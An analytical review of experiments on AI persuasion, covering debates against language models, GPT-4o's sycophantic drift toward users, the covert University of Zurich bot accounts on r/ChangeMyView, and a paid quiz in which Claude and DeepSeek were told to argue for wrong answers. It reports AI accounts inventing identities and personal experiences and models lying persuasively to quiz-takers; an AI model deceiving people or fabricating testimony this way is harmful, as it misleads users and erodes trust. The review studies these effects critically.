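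Participants who believed they had debated an AI had 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent. People may find it easier to concede a point when no person gets the satisfaction of winning it. But the persuasion may also have led to the belief, if people met an unusually good argument and concluded that a machine must have written it. Salvi and colleagues asked participants to guess only after the debate, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. Doing so would take an experiment that varies what people believe about their opponent. Adjusting for the belief lowers the main result only from 81.2% to 70.2%.

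### Open conversations in Hebrew

Debates with fixed turns suit language models, which don't have to decide when to speak or when to end the conversation. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, removed most of that structure. They asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions in Hebrew about Israeli policy, including whether to tax food high in saturated fat and whether the courts have too much or too little power relative to the government. Half of the participants then discussed all five questions with a partner on Telegram for as long as they liked, while the other half only read a paragraph on each question. In each group, half the participants had a human partner or writer and half had an AI, and they knew in advance which it was. Everyone then answered the five questions again.

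GPT-4 wrote the bot's Telegram messages, and a second model, GPT-4o, shortened and rephrased them to match the participant's style. The bot had a name, an occupation and a randomly chosen opinion on each question.

| Format | Answers changed, human source | Answers changed, AI source |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram conversation | 23.6% | 19.2% |
| Written paragraphs | 21.2% | 18.4% |

None of the differences was significant, and Havin and Kleinman conclude that people and AI were about equally persuasive, in conversation as well as in writing. Their two smaller pilot experiments with Telegram conversations slightly favoured the bot instead, with 23.6% of answers changed after talking with the bot and 21% after talking with a person. That suggests there is no consistent difference, but the main experiment was too small to rule one out. Each cell of the table contains 250 answers from 50 people.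 Even if those answers were independent, the true difference in the Telegram conversations could be anything from about 3 points in favour of the bot to about 12 points in favour of people.

A bigger problem with calling these changes persuasion is that a changed answer counted whichever way it went, including away from the partner's view, and there was no control group. Havin and Kleinman show that the share of changed answers was significantly above zero, but this shows little because a share cannot be negative. Their better evidence is that people changed their answers more often when they initially disagreed with their partner, especially in the live conversations. The pattern was less clear for the AI-written paragraphs, so some of those changes may have been noise.

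The bot and the human partners also had different instructions. The bot was told to be assertive, give examples and acknowledge counterarguments. Human pairs were told only to discuss all five topics, and were not asked to persuade each other. So a bot that was trying to argue did about as well as people who were just talking. However, Havin and Kleinman point out that the bot might have done better if participants had not known it was a bot.

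### People moving a model's stance

Havin and Kleinman also wondered whether the bot kept to its opinions during a long conversation, but did not measure it. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They recruited 266 adults in the United States, again through Prolific and for flat pay, and gave each person one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. After participants rated their agreement, two groups debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The model had instructions to argue strongly for the opposite side, and in one group it also had the participant's personal details and earlier opinions. A control group instead read a single opposing statement and could search the web.

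Jiang and colleagues conclude that people barely shifted while the model shifted substantially. On a five-point scale, participants changed their rating by an average of 0.75 points after reading the statement, 0.87 after debating the standard chatbot and 0.93 after debating the personalised one. The chat groups did not differ significantly from the readers. The model's rating moved by 1.19 points in the standard group and 1.48 in the personalised group.

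Their other figures cast some doubt on the first half of that conclusion. The averages above ignore the direction of each change, so a participant who moved one point away from the model's position counts the same as one who moved one point towards it. The team also measured the gap between participant and model, which shrank by 1.75 points in the standard group, from 3.46 to 1.71. The model's movement can explain at most 1.19 of those points, so participants must have moved at least 0.56 points towards the model's original position on average. The gap stayed practically the same among the readers, who saw a fixed statement, which means that their changes in the two directions must have cancelled out.

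If the published averages are correct, debating the chatbot moved people towards its side, while reading a statement did not. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, and their figures call for some caution because they report a final sample of 259 but three groups that sum to 249. Even so, their study is only weak evidence that people resist persuasion by chatbots.

The study also leaves the effect of personalisation unclear. Jiang and colleagues write that personalisation amplified the shifts in both the model and people, but they compared each chat group with the readers rather than comparing the chat groups with each other. The model moved 0.29 points more in the personalised group, which is not statistically significant going by the published means and standard deviations, and people moved a negligible 0.06 points more.

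#### How a model comes to have a stance

These experiments take a person's stance to be the answer they give when asked, and Jiang and colleagues treated the model in much the same way. They instructed it to start at either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", and checked in a sample of 100 arguments that it argued for the assigned side. After the debate, they gave the model the conversation history and asked it for a rating, a confidence score and a written argument. The model's "opinion change" is the difference between its starting stance and this final rating.

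To check whether GPT-4o's ratings matched the stance in its text, the team had two people and another model, GPT-4.1, judge 50 of the final arguments. GPT-4o's own rating matched the majority verdict in 66% of cases. The two people did not always agree, so some of the mismatch comes from the difficulty of the task. An average shift of more than a point is probably too large to be an artefact of these mismatches, but its exact size is uncertain.

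#### Persuasion or accommodation

A model can change its stance because the other side made a good case, or because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it. Sycophancy is a common side effect of training models to give answers that users like, and it would produce the same ratings as honest persuasion.

Several things suggest that the model was accommodating participants. Different kinds of argument worked almost equally well, whereas one would expect some to work much better than others if the model were responding to the strength of the case. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the strategy in each message, and the model moved after 41% of logical arguments, 40% of personal stories and 40% of emotional appeals. (Their abstract says personal stories were the most likely to trigger a change, but these rates do not support that.) In one debate, about whether apps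 should be allowed to sell location data, a participant merely remarked that it felt dystopian, and the model's next reply sided more with the participant. However, the labels are unreliable. One of the researchers checked a sample of messages written by people and found that 31 of the labels were right and 30 were wrong.

GPT-4o's change of position also does not outlast the conversation. Participants' messages did not alter the model itself, so with the same instructions it would start the next debate at "strongly agree" again. A person who has come to oppose GPS trackers for children, by contrast, may still oppose them next week and tell a neighbour.

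This does not prove that the model was accommodating participants rather than being persuaded by them. It usually ended near the middle of the scale instead of adopting the participant's view, and a fair-minded debater who hears a sensible objection might do the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to hold the user's position fixed and vary the quality of the arguments. A model that gives as much ground to bad arguments as to good ones is accommodating. Jiang and colleagues did not run this test, but accommodation seems the better description for now, and it would also fit how readily agents in the diet game switched sides.

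Participants felt that the model had moved closer to them, but by less than the ratings indicated. They scored it about 4.5 on a nine-point scale for excessive agreement.

The drift complicates any experiment in which a model is meant to persuade. Salvi and colleagues largely avoided it, since GPT-4 wrote only three short arguments and its instructions assigned it one side of a debate. In an open conversation, a model may spend the second half defending a weaker version of its position. That could make it less persuasive than a model that held firm, or more persuasive if people respond well to a partner who concedes something. Nobody has compared models that drift with models that hold firm in these experiments.

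### Winning over judges instead of opponents

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates. In this format, one side proposes a motion and the other opposes it. Each debate had six turns. Five raters read each debate without knowing who had written what, picked a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality.

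The model won 51.2% of the time. This is presumably its share of the 500 individual verdicts, or 256 of them, because wins out of 100 debates would give a whole-number percentage. Raters of the same debate tend to agree to some extent, so the margin of error is between 4 and 10 percentage points either way. The model was roughly even with its opponents as a group.

The model looks a little better on the quality scores, where it came 6th of the 21 debaters on average. Belluzzo and colleagues found that it generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most aspects of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing it was. The average covers all 11 aspects, including presentation, which may be why the model ranked above three quarters of the human debaters but won only about half of the verdicts. The rankings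 are also rough, because the 20 people shared 100 debates, an average of five each.

In 2019, IBM's Project Debater lost its best-known debate to an experienced human debater, so Llama's even record against 20 of them is progress. But it does not show that Llama could have changed its opponents' minds. A judge has agreed to weigh both cases, while an opponent has spent the debate building arguments for one side and looking for replies to the other. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, people ended up leaning further towards the side they had argued.

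Judges can also reward a confident, clear speech that has not changed their own view. In debates between models on subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* likewise found that arguments that were more persuasive to the judge were not always rated more highly.

Jiang and colleagues saw a similar difference between the messages people marked as persuasive and those that came before a change in stance. Among the 73 participants who changed their rating during the study, people most often marked messages built around a personal story as persuasive (50%), but their stance most often shifted after questions that invited them to think about real organisations or sources (83%). One participant marked a reply that drew on their own example as persuasive, then restated their original view more firmly. The sample is small, and the rates exaggerate how often any message worked because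 they leave out participants whose rating did not change.

The two achievements are related. Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their own view of the motion before and after reading, and raters tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that was the model or a person. Some may have been persuaded by the better case, while others may have come to favour a position for other reasons and then judged its defender the winner. But all of them were readers with no stake in the debate. To find out whether a model is better than strong debaters at changing the mind of the person it is talking to, researchers have to measure that person's opinion, as later contests with champion debaters did.

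## Covert AI accounts on a forum that rewards changed views, 2024 to 2025

In the games described so far, the human players had all signed up for a study. Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, have played a similar game without an experimenter since 2013. One member posts a view and the reasons for it, and others argue against it. The poster, who is the target, rewards any reply that changed their view with a "delta", named after the mathematical symbol for change.

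From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used accounts run by language models to comment on the forum. They reported that these accounts earned deltas, the forum's award for changing someone's view, at three to six times the human rate. The posters did not know that they were talking to a machine or taking part in an experiment. The forum's moderators informed users in April 2025, and within days the researchers decided not to publish the results.

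### What a delta measures

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes the forum's rules. Posters have to explain their view in at least 500 characters and answer challengers promptly. They award a delta by replying with the symbol and explaining how their view changed. A program called DeltaBot then adds the delta to the persuader's total on a public leaderboard.

Most posters keep their view, even though they invited people to change it. Tan and colleagues looked at discussions from the forum's first years with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster. About 70% ended without a delta.

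A delta can also stand for different amounts of change. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, distinguish posters who abandon their view, posters who modify it and posters who only concede a good point. All three can give the same delta. In one example from the Zurich researchers' unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers in shortage subjects gave one delta to a reply that raised neglected factors and another to someone who suggested paying all teachers more. Neither delta shows that the poster had given up the original proposal.

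In other ways, deltas undercount persuasion, because they leave out posters who change their minds a week later or don't care to admit it, and everyone else who reads the discussion. Nobody checks whether the recorded changes last.

Because the target awards the points, a persuader may also earn them by being agreeable. Freeborn and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in replies on the forum. They found that replies that conceded something or showed empathy were more likely to earn a delta, while replies that attacked the poster's assumptions were less likely to. A gentle approach may change more minds, or posters may prefer to give credit to people who were nice to them, and the deltas are consistent with both explanations.

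### How the researchers ran the accounts

The researchers' software first discarded posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, since the models might not have it. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, a separate model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. Replies in these two conditions came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the third condition, "community aligned", they came from a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had earned deltas.

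For every post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The winning reply went up after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The researchers started with 34 accounts, according to the Washington Post report *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, which hid their posts from other members but still let the accounts see the forum. The remaining 13 posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day.

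The moderators counted about 1,700 comments in the whole experiment, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. The draft covers replies to 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
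| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Each post was randomly assigned to an AI condition, so the comparisons between the first three rows are the soundest part of the study. They show no clear benefit from profiling. Personalised replies did 1.2 points better than generic ones, well within the margin of error. Earlier debates in which GPT-4 had personal data also left it unclear whether personalisation helps.

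The community-aligned replies, which came from a model trained on successful comments, earned about half as many deltas as the generic ones. The training seems to have made the replies less persuasive, though the difference may instead come from using one model rather than three.

### Whether the human baseline was fair

Software chose the posts that the AI accounts answered, while people in the human baseline chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. The experiment had no condition in which a person replied to a randomly chosen post, so the human baseline was not part of the same randomisation.

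It is hard to say which side this favoured overall. People can pick subjects they know about, which should help them. But the 2.7% also includes hasty replies, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The filter removed posts about recent events, and views on current politics may be unusually hard to change.

The AI accounts also replied quickly. Tan and colleagues found that the first two challengers in a busy discussion were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth, even when they were new to the forum. The Zurich researchers write that their results hold after accounting for the time between post and reply, but give no figures.

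One of the researchers' choices favoured human commenters. They counted only direct replies to the post, which under the forum's rules must challenge the view, and credited a reply if a delta appeared anywhere in the exchange below it. This excluded jokes, side conversations and messages of agreement.

The missing posts are a bigger worry, because more than half of the posts that the AI accounts answered were gone by the time of the analysis. If those posts had less committed authors, dropping them would raise the AI's success rate, and it is unclear from the draft whether the researchers also dropped such posts from the human baseline. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the AI accounts earned about 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. Even if all the other posts had produced none, the rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is more than twice the human baseline but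 far below six times.

Baselines from other research vary widely. *ARGUS* (2026) found deltas on 2.3% of comments in a hand-labelled sample from the forum, close to the Zurich figure. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) puts the typical success rate of counterarguments at 10% to 15%, presumably because it counts a narrower selection of comments. Against this higher baseline, the generic and personalised replies would look only slightly better than people's, and the community-aligned ones slightly worse.

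The researchers also compared the AI accounts with individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile of these members, and in the 98th among "experts", who had already earned at least 30 deltas. This partly answers the objection about careless replies. But the experts chose which posts to answer, and it is unclear from the draft whether their rates include follow-up comments. If they do, an expert who needed four comments to earn one delta would score 25%, while an AI account that earned one with its only comment would score 100%.

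The AI accounts probably earned deltas more often than the average commenter, though how much more often is uncertain. The experiment cannot show whether they would have beaten a skilled, equally motivated person answering the same posts.

### Invented lives

Some accounts also made up personal backgrounds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape and another that argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

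Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?*, using a language model to label the tactics in each.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Cites an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Claims authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
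| Claims an identity of its own | 42.9% |
| Claims formal credentials | 3.9% |
| Agrees with or concedes something | 72.6% |
| Disagrees, corrects or reframes | 93.3% |

A language model has no personal experience, so every claim in the second row was made up. The last two rows add up to 165.9%, so at least 65.9% of the comments contained both agreement and disagreement. Freeborn and colleagues found that conceding a point was associated with more deltas but challenging the poster's assumptions was associated with fewer, so it is unclear whether this mix helped the accounts.

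Some of these shares are probably too high. The 46.1% is supposed to count references to the other person's characteristics, but the paper's examples include a comment about mental-health diagnoses that qualified because it mentioned "teenagers". Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, so they may have read the category broadly. The 46.1% does not show that the accounts tailored almost half of their comments to the poster.

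Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for cues that encourage mental shortcuts. The most common, in 43.8% of comments, was using a vivid case to suggest that something happens often. Some of those comments were also among the 40.5% that judged how likely something was by how well it fitted a stereotype or a coherent story. Confirmation bias, which the abstract lists among the most prevalent cues, appeared in 24.4%.

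According to Jaidka and Ahmed, people on the forum claim authority less often than the AI accounts did and mix agreement and disagreement more evenly. They base this on earlier research and did not label human comments from the same discussions. 93.3% of the AI comments expressed disagreement, which is unsurprising because the forum requires direct replies to disagree with something.

Nobody has shown how much the invented identities helped. The experiment had no condition in which the accounts had to be honest about themselves, the archive does not label comments by condition, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which tactics earned deltas. If a made-up survivor changed a poster's mind about sexual violence, the poster was responding to false testimony that they had reason to take seriously. Human members can lie too, but most presumably describe only experiences they have had. Part of the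 AI's lead may therefore come from invented evidence rather than better arguments.

### The case for concealment and the case against

The researchers argued that they could not have run the study openly. They said that people who know about an experiment, and may be paid for it, behave differently from people who are unaware of the persuader, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors" (statement quoted by Ho). They considered the forum an unusually ethical place for the test because its members ask for arguments against their views. They apologised for breaking the rule against undisclosed AI but thought the subject important enough to justify it.

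There is a reasonable case for not disclosing AI accounts in such experiments. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a test on YouTube with an account that identified itself as an AI. Some viewers debated with it, but one replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further. An influence campaign would not label its accounts, so an experiment with labelled accounts would probably underestimate what such a campaign could do.

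However, researchers can hide which players are AI without hiding that there is an experiment. The students in the diet game agreed to take part in a study and learned about the agents afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) later tested covert persuasion on participants enrolled in a trial. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators to announce that some accounts would be AI for a few months, without saying which. This would have made members more suspicious and the results less realistic, but anyone who objected could have stayed away.

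In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) write that they would have refused if asked. They call the forum "a decidedly human space" and reject the claim that only an experiment on unwitting people could have produced these insights. They point out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method deceives nobody, but the original posters cannot award a delta to a new reply.

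Another objection was that the researchers profiled forum members. They used a model to search members' old comments, written for other purposes, for clues to ethnicity and politics. The model's instructions, which the researchers published and 404 Media quoted in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and that the model did not need to worry about privacy.

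Critics largely agreed about this case, though they disagreed about whether deception is ever acceptable in research. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told the Washington Post that high social value can justify deception, though informed consent remains central to research ethics. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst ethics violations she had seen, in a post quoted by Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more worried about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people.

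If the justification for deceiving people is the knowledge gained, the study has to be able to produce that knowledge. This one was supposed to show how AI compares with people in a real setting, but it had no human condition for comparison. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, also called its scientific quality dubious and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics" (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

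### What happened afterwards

A University of Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the plan for the Reddit study in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". In non-binding advice, it told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators say that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

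The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators filed a complaint, and the committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But the university defended publication at that stage, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April.

Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. By 30 April, the university had said that the researchers had decided not to publish. The researchers later issued a "full and deeply felt apology". The committee promised to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before future experiments.

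The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that nobody at the university was working on it when it ran. It is unclear how this fits with the formal warning, unless the principal investigator was someone other than the lead researcher. The university and the moderators have never publicly named the researchers, and neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced the outcome of the inquiry or the legal demands.

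The study remains unpublished in 2026, although Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft. Clubic's *Et pourquoi pas ?* (2026) reports that Reddit now uses language models to find fake accounts. But Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) notes that Reddit asks for proof that an account belongs to a person only when it suspects a bot. The Zurich researchers reported that no forum member ever raised such a suspicion about their comments, so catching a similar experiment today would depend on Reddit's own systems, which apparently noticed 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts.

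## A quiz that pays both persuader and target, 2025

The Reddit researchers compared their AI accounts with people who had chosen which posts to answer and earned nothing but deltas. In February 2025, while those accounts were still posting, Liu and colleagues ran a quiz that avoided both weaknesses by randomly assigning targets to a person or a model and letting persuasive people win money. The study first circulated in May 2025 under the names of Schoenegger, Salvi, Liu and colleagues. The version revised in 2026 adds a second model and looks more closely at why people followed the models.

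### How the quiz worked

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people in the United States through Prolific. Of these, 354 were persuaders and 888 were targets. Among the targets, 180 took the quiz alone, 354 had a human persuader, and 354 had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their persuader.

Each target answered ten questions from a pool of 54. A third of the pool were true-or-false questions, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Another third were choices between a real answer and an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted "The Scream" or "The Ballet of the Swan". The rest were forecasts for two weeks ahead, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher than it had that day.

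For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and told only the persuader which. The same persuader therefore helped a target on some questions and misled them on others. Persuaders also saw the correct answer or, for forecasts, the trend over the previous two weeks. The two players took turns typing for two to three minutes and sent at least two messages each. The target then chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

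Targets knew that their partner might be an AI and had read that its input "may or may not be helpful". They did not know that about half of the advice would be wrong. Claude's instructions described the quiz as a role-playing game to which the target had consented. Claude was allowed to lie and, if asked, had to pretend that it was guiding the target to the right answer. It also had to write casually and make the occasional typo.

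Everyone earned £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive people, the 50 most accurate targets with a partner and the 25 most accurate targets without one each received a £10 bonus. Because the bonuses depended on rank, no single answer earned money by itself. The bonus averaged £1.41 per eligible persuader and 71p per eligible target with a partner. Those are small sums, although Liu and colleagues report that participants who wrote to them considered £10 a significant bonus.

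### What a checkable answer adds

Every answer in the quiz is right or wrong, so the same experiment can measure both how much a persuader teaches people and how much it misleads them. In the diet game, when a student gave up meat, nobody could tell whether the change had left them better informed.

The bonuses also make the comparison between models and people fairer than in the debates against GPT-4, where the human debaters earned a flat fee. Targets with money at stake have less reason to agree with a partner out of politeness.

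A drawback of this design is that the questions matter little outside the quiz. A person can give up a mistaken belief about the capital of Vanuatu without embarrassment or falling out with friends. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made people easier to persuade than they would be on a subject tied to their identity.

### Claude against paid persuaders

| Partner | Compliance, all questions | Compliance, truthful | Compliance, deceptive | Accuracy, truthful | Accuracy, deceptive |
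|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 59.9% | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Human persuaders and Claude both raised accuracy above the solo score of 70.2% when they argued for the right answer and lowered it when they argued for the wrong one, but Claude had a larger effect in both directions. Overall, the compliance rate was 7.6 percentage points higher with Claude than with human persuaders (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6).

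Claude's lead was 10.3 points in deceptive persuasion and 3.5 points in truthful persuasion. On each of 12 of the 54 questions, more than 90% of the people working alone answered correctly, so a truthful persuader could hardly improve accuracy. When Liu and colleagues dropped these questions, the truthful lead shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant, while the deceptive lead stayed at almost ten points. On the remaining questions, targets gave the wrong answer half the time when Claude argued for it and 40.5% of the time when a person did.

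Even without the easiest questions, a truthful persuader had less room to move people, so the results do not show that Claude is better at lying than at telling the truth. A later experiment, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), largely removed this imbalance by using 30 questions on science, logic and probability that students initially got right only 49% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then argued against each student's own answer to a question they were unsure about. It won the student over in 76% of cases when arguing for the right answer and 82% when arguing for the wrong one, a difference that was not significant. When people do not know the answer, arguing for the right one seems to give a persuader little advantage.

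Some of the lies in the quiz were elaborate. One question was whether Charles Darwin sailed on the Beagle, which he did. A human persuader told the target that the ship was the Terrier and claimed to have read all the letters between Darwin and the captain. Claude told another target that the ship was the Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. Both Claude and the human persuader invented personal histories to support their arguments, as the accounts on Reddit had.

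Because about half of the advice was wrong, the gains and losses should roughly cancel out over a whole quiz. For human persuaders they cancel exactly, since the average of 78.0% and 62.4% is 70.2%, the same as the score of people working alone. For Claude the average is 68.8%. Overall, two minutes of conversation per question made targets more confident but no more accurate. Average confidence was 66.5 among people working alone, 75.3 among those with a human partner and 78.9 among those with Claude.

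#### Why compliance and accuracy do not match

When the persuader argues for the right answer, a target who picks it counts as both compliant and accurate. The two truthful columns in the table should therefore be identical, but they differ by seven points for human persuaders.

The forecasts are part of the reason. Nobody knew the correct answers during the quiz, so Liu and colleagues measured compliance against the two-week trend and accuracy against what eventually happened. Suppose petrol prices in California had been falling and a truthful persuader convinced the target that they would keep falling. If prices then rose, the target had complied but given a wrong answer. The trend continued for 14 of the 18 forecasts.

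This cannot be the whole explanation, because a gap remains when the forecasts are excluded. On the other questions, truthful human persuaders achieved 89.8% compliance but 85.4% accuracy. Such a gap would arise if one measure counted unanswered questions as wrong and the other left them out, but Liu and colleagues say both measures cover only answered questions. They do not explain the difference. The gap does not undermine the main result, since Claude led on both measures.

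### A second model, but no second group of people

The follow-up tested DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company, with 374 targets, while another 185 people took the quiz alone. Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with six questions about personal finance and twelve about conspiracy theories. Half of the theories were true, such as the claim that tobacco companies hid evidence of the harm from smoking, and half were false, such as the claim that a Hollywood studio staged the Moon landings.

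DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues conclude that it was better than human persuaders at misleading people but no better at steering them to the truth.

That comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the follow-up had no human persuaders. The human figures come from the February experiment, so targets were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person. The quizzes also differed. On the trivia and invented-answer questions that both used, targets followed wrong advice 34.7% of the time when it came from DeepSeek and 28.2% when it came from a person. But DeepSeek's targets answered those questions mixed in with others about finance and conspiracies. Targets whose partner had just insisted that the Moon landings were fake may have been more suspicious for the rest of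 the quiz, in which case the figures understate how persuasive DeepSeek was.

The last of the four experiments by Jones and colleagues is better evidence that Claude's result was not a fluke, because it tested people and language models side by side. Participants followed the models' advice 83% of the time and other people's advice 65% of the time.

### How trust changed over ten questions

Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. In a linear model of the February data, compliance with Claude started about 13 points above compliance with humans and fell by about one point with each further question, while compliance with humans stayed level. By the tenth question, Claude's lead was about 4 points.

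Almost all of the decline in compliance over the quiz came from questions on which the model was lying, while compliance with true advice remained stable. People seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, or at least more willing to trust their own knowledge over a confident claim. A general loss of trust in their partner should have made them ignore good advice as well.

Liu and colleagues traced this to moments when a target recognized a lie. Targets learned the correct answers only after the quiz, so during it they could recognize a falsehood only from what they already knew. The researchers therefore looked at people who had answered correctly despite Claude's arguments for a wrong answer, and found that they complied substantially less often afterwards. They found no such drop with human persuaders. People who resist one lie may know more or be more suspicious, which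 would make them resist later lies too, but if that explained the drop, it should also have appeared with human persuaders.

Arguing for wrong answers reduced compliance more when the persuader was a model than when it was a person. The evidence suggests this was because of how the models wrote, rather than because targets recognised them as AI and judged them more harshly. About 91% of targets paired with Claude correctly guessed that it was an AI, but 51% of those with a human partner also believed they were talking to one, and compliance in this second group did not fall significantly when their partner argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues caution that the groups were small.

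The models were also more repetitive than people. The researchers used a later Claude model to count repeated phrases and sentence patterns, and it found 5.3 per quiz for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for people. Targets may have grown tired of the style or learned to recognise it, but tiredness alone would not explain why only the false advice lost its effect.

#### When people can't catch the lie

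Whether influence fades seems to depend on what people can check. Jones and colleagues gave each participant five conversations with the same assistant. In the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In one experiment, students also learned the correct answer after every conversation, and they adjusted quickly. Among conversations where the assistant disagreed with the student, the always-right assistant won 80% in the first round and 95% in the fourth, while the always-wrong assistant fell from 56% to 35%.

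Without this feedback, the adjustment disappeared. People followed the advice 48% of the time when the assistant had always been wrong, and 38% of the time when it had always been right. The quiz gave no feedback either, yet its targets became more resistant. The most likely reason is that they knew more of the answers. Many of the questions were very easy, so a liar was bound to contradict something they were sure of. The students in the later experiments were close to guessing, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against. The quiz also ran for twice as many rounds, which gave targets more chances to notice that they were being misled.

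Feedback gave students limited protection. After giving four wrong answers in a row, the assistant still persuaded 61% of students to switch on a fifth question, which the researchers had chosen because the student was unsure about it. About 40% would have switched by chance. Students knew by then that the assistant was often wrong, but when asked why, they rated honest mistakes about as likely as deliberate deception.

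This affects how far the decline in the quiz carries over to ordinary use. People mostly ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and may not find out for months whether the answer was right, which puts them in much the same position as the students without feedback.

### Whether sounding certain explains the lead

Claude's messages were longer than those of human persuaders, used harder vocabulary and sounded more certain. People used about 40% more hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", while the models used far more "maximizers", such as "absolutely" and "completely". Liu and colleagues suspect that sounding certain helped the models persuade people, who tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

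They tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups is explained by something else that also differs between them. The analysis combines how many more maximizers Claude used than people did with how much more compliance persuaders of the same kind got when they used more maximizers. As an invented example, if Claude used one more maximizer per hundred words, and each such increase went with two more points of compliance, maximizers would account for two points of Claude's lead.

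In the analysis, maximizers accounted for a significant part of the lead. Message length also seemed to explain some of it when the researchers tested it alone, but not when they considered several features together. Emotional language made no significant difference.

This exploratory result is worth following up, but it does not establish that maximizers persuade people. The study did not randomly assign some persuaders to sound certain, so maximizers may only have accompanied whatever persuaded the target, such as a specific and relevant detail. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since it is easy to be emphatic with a target who has already begun to agree.

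The word count is also crude. Liu and colleagues give "definitely" as an example of a maximizer, and Claude used it repeatedly in the sample conversations they published, but it is not among the eight words they counted. They did count "ultimately", which often has nothing to do with certainty. A fuller list might have shown a stronger effect or none.

A direct test would have the same model make the same claims with and without the emphatic words. Without such a test, the explanation remains uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI was more persuasive than people even though it used fewer maximizers.

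The models' certainty might also help explain why they lost influence. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on human advisers, in which confidence made people more credible at first but could count against them once they turned out to be wrong. This would explain both Claude's early lead and its decline, but nobody tested it in the quiz.

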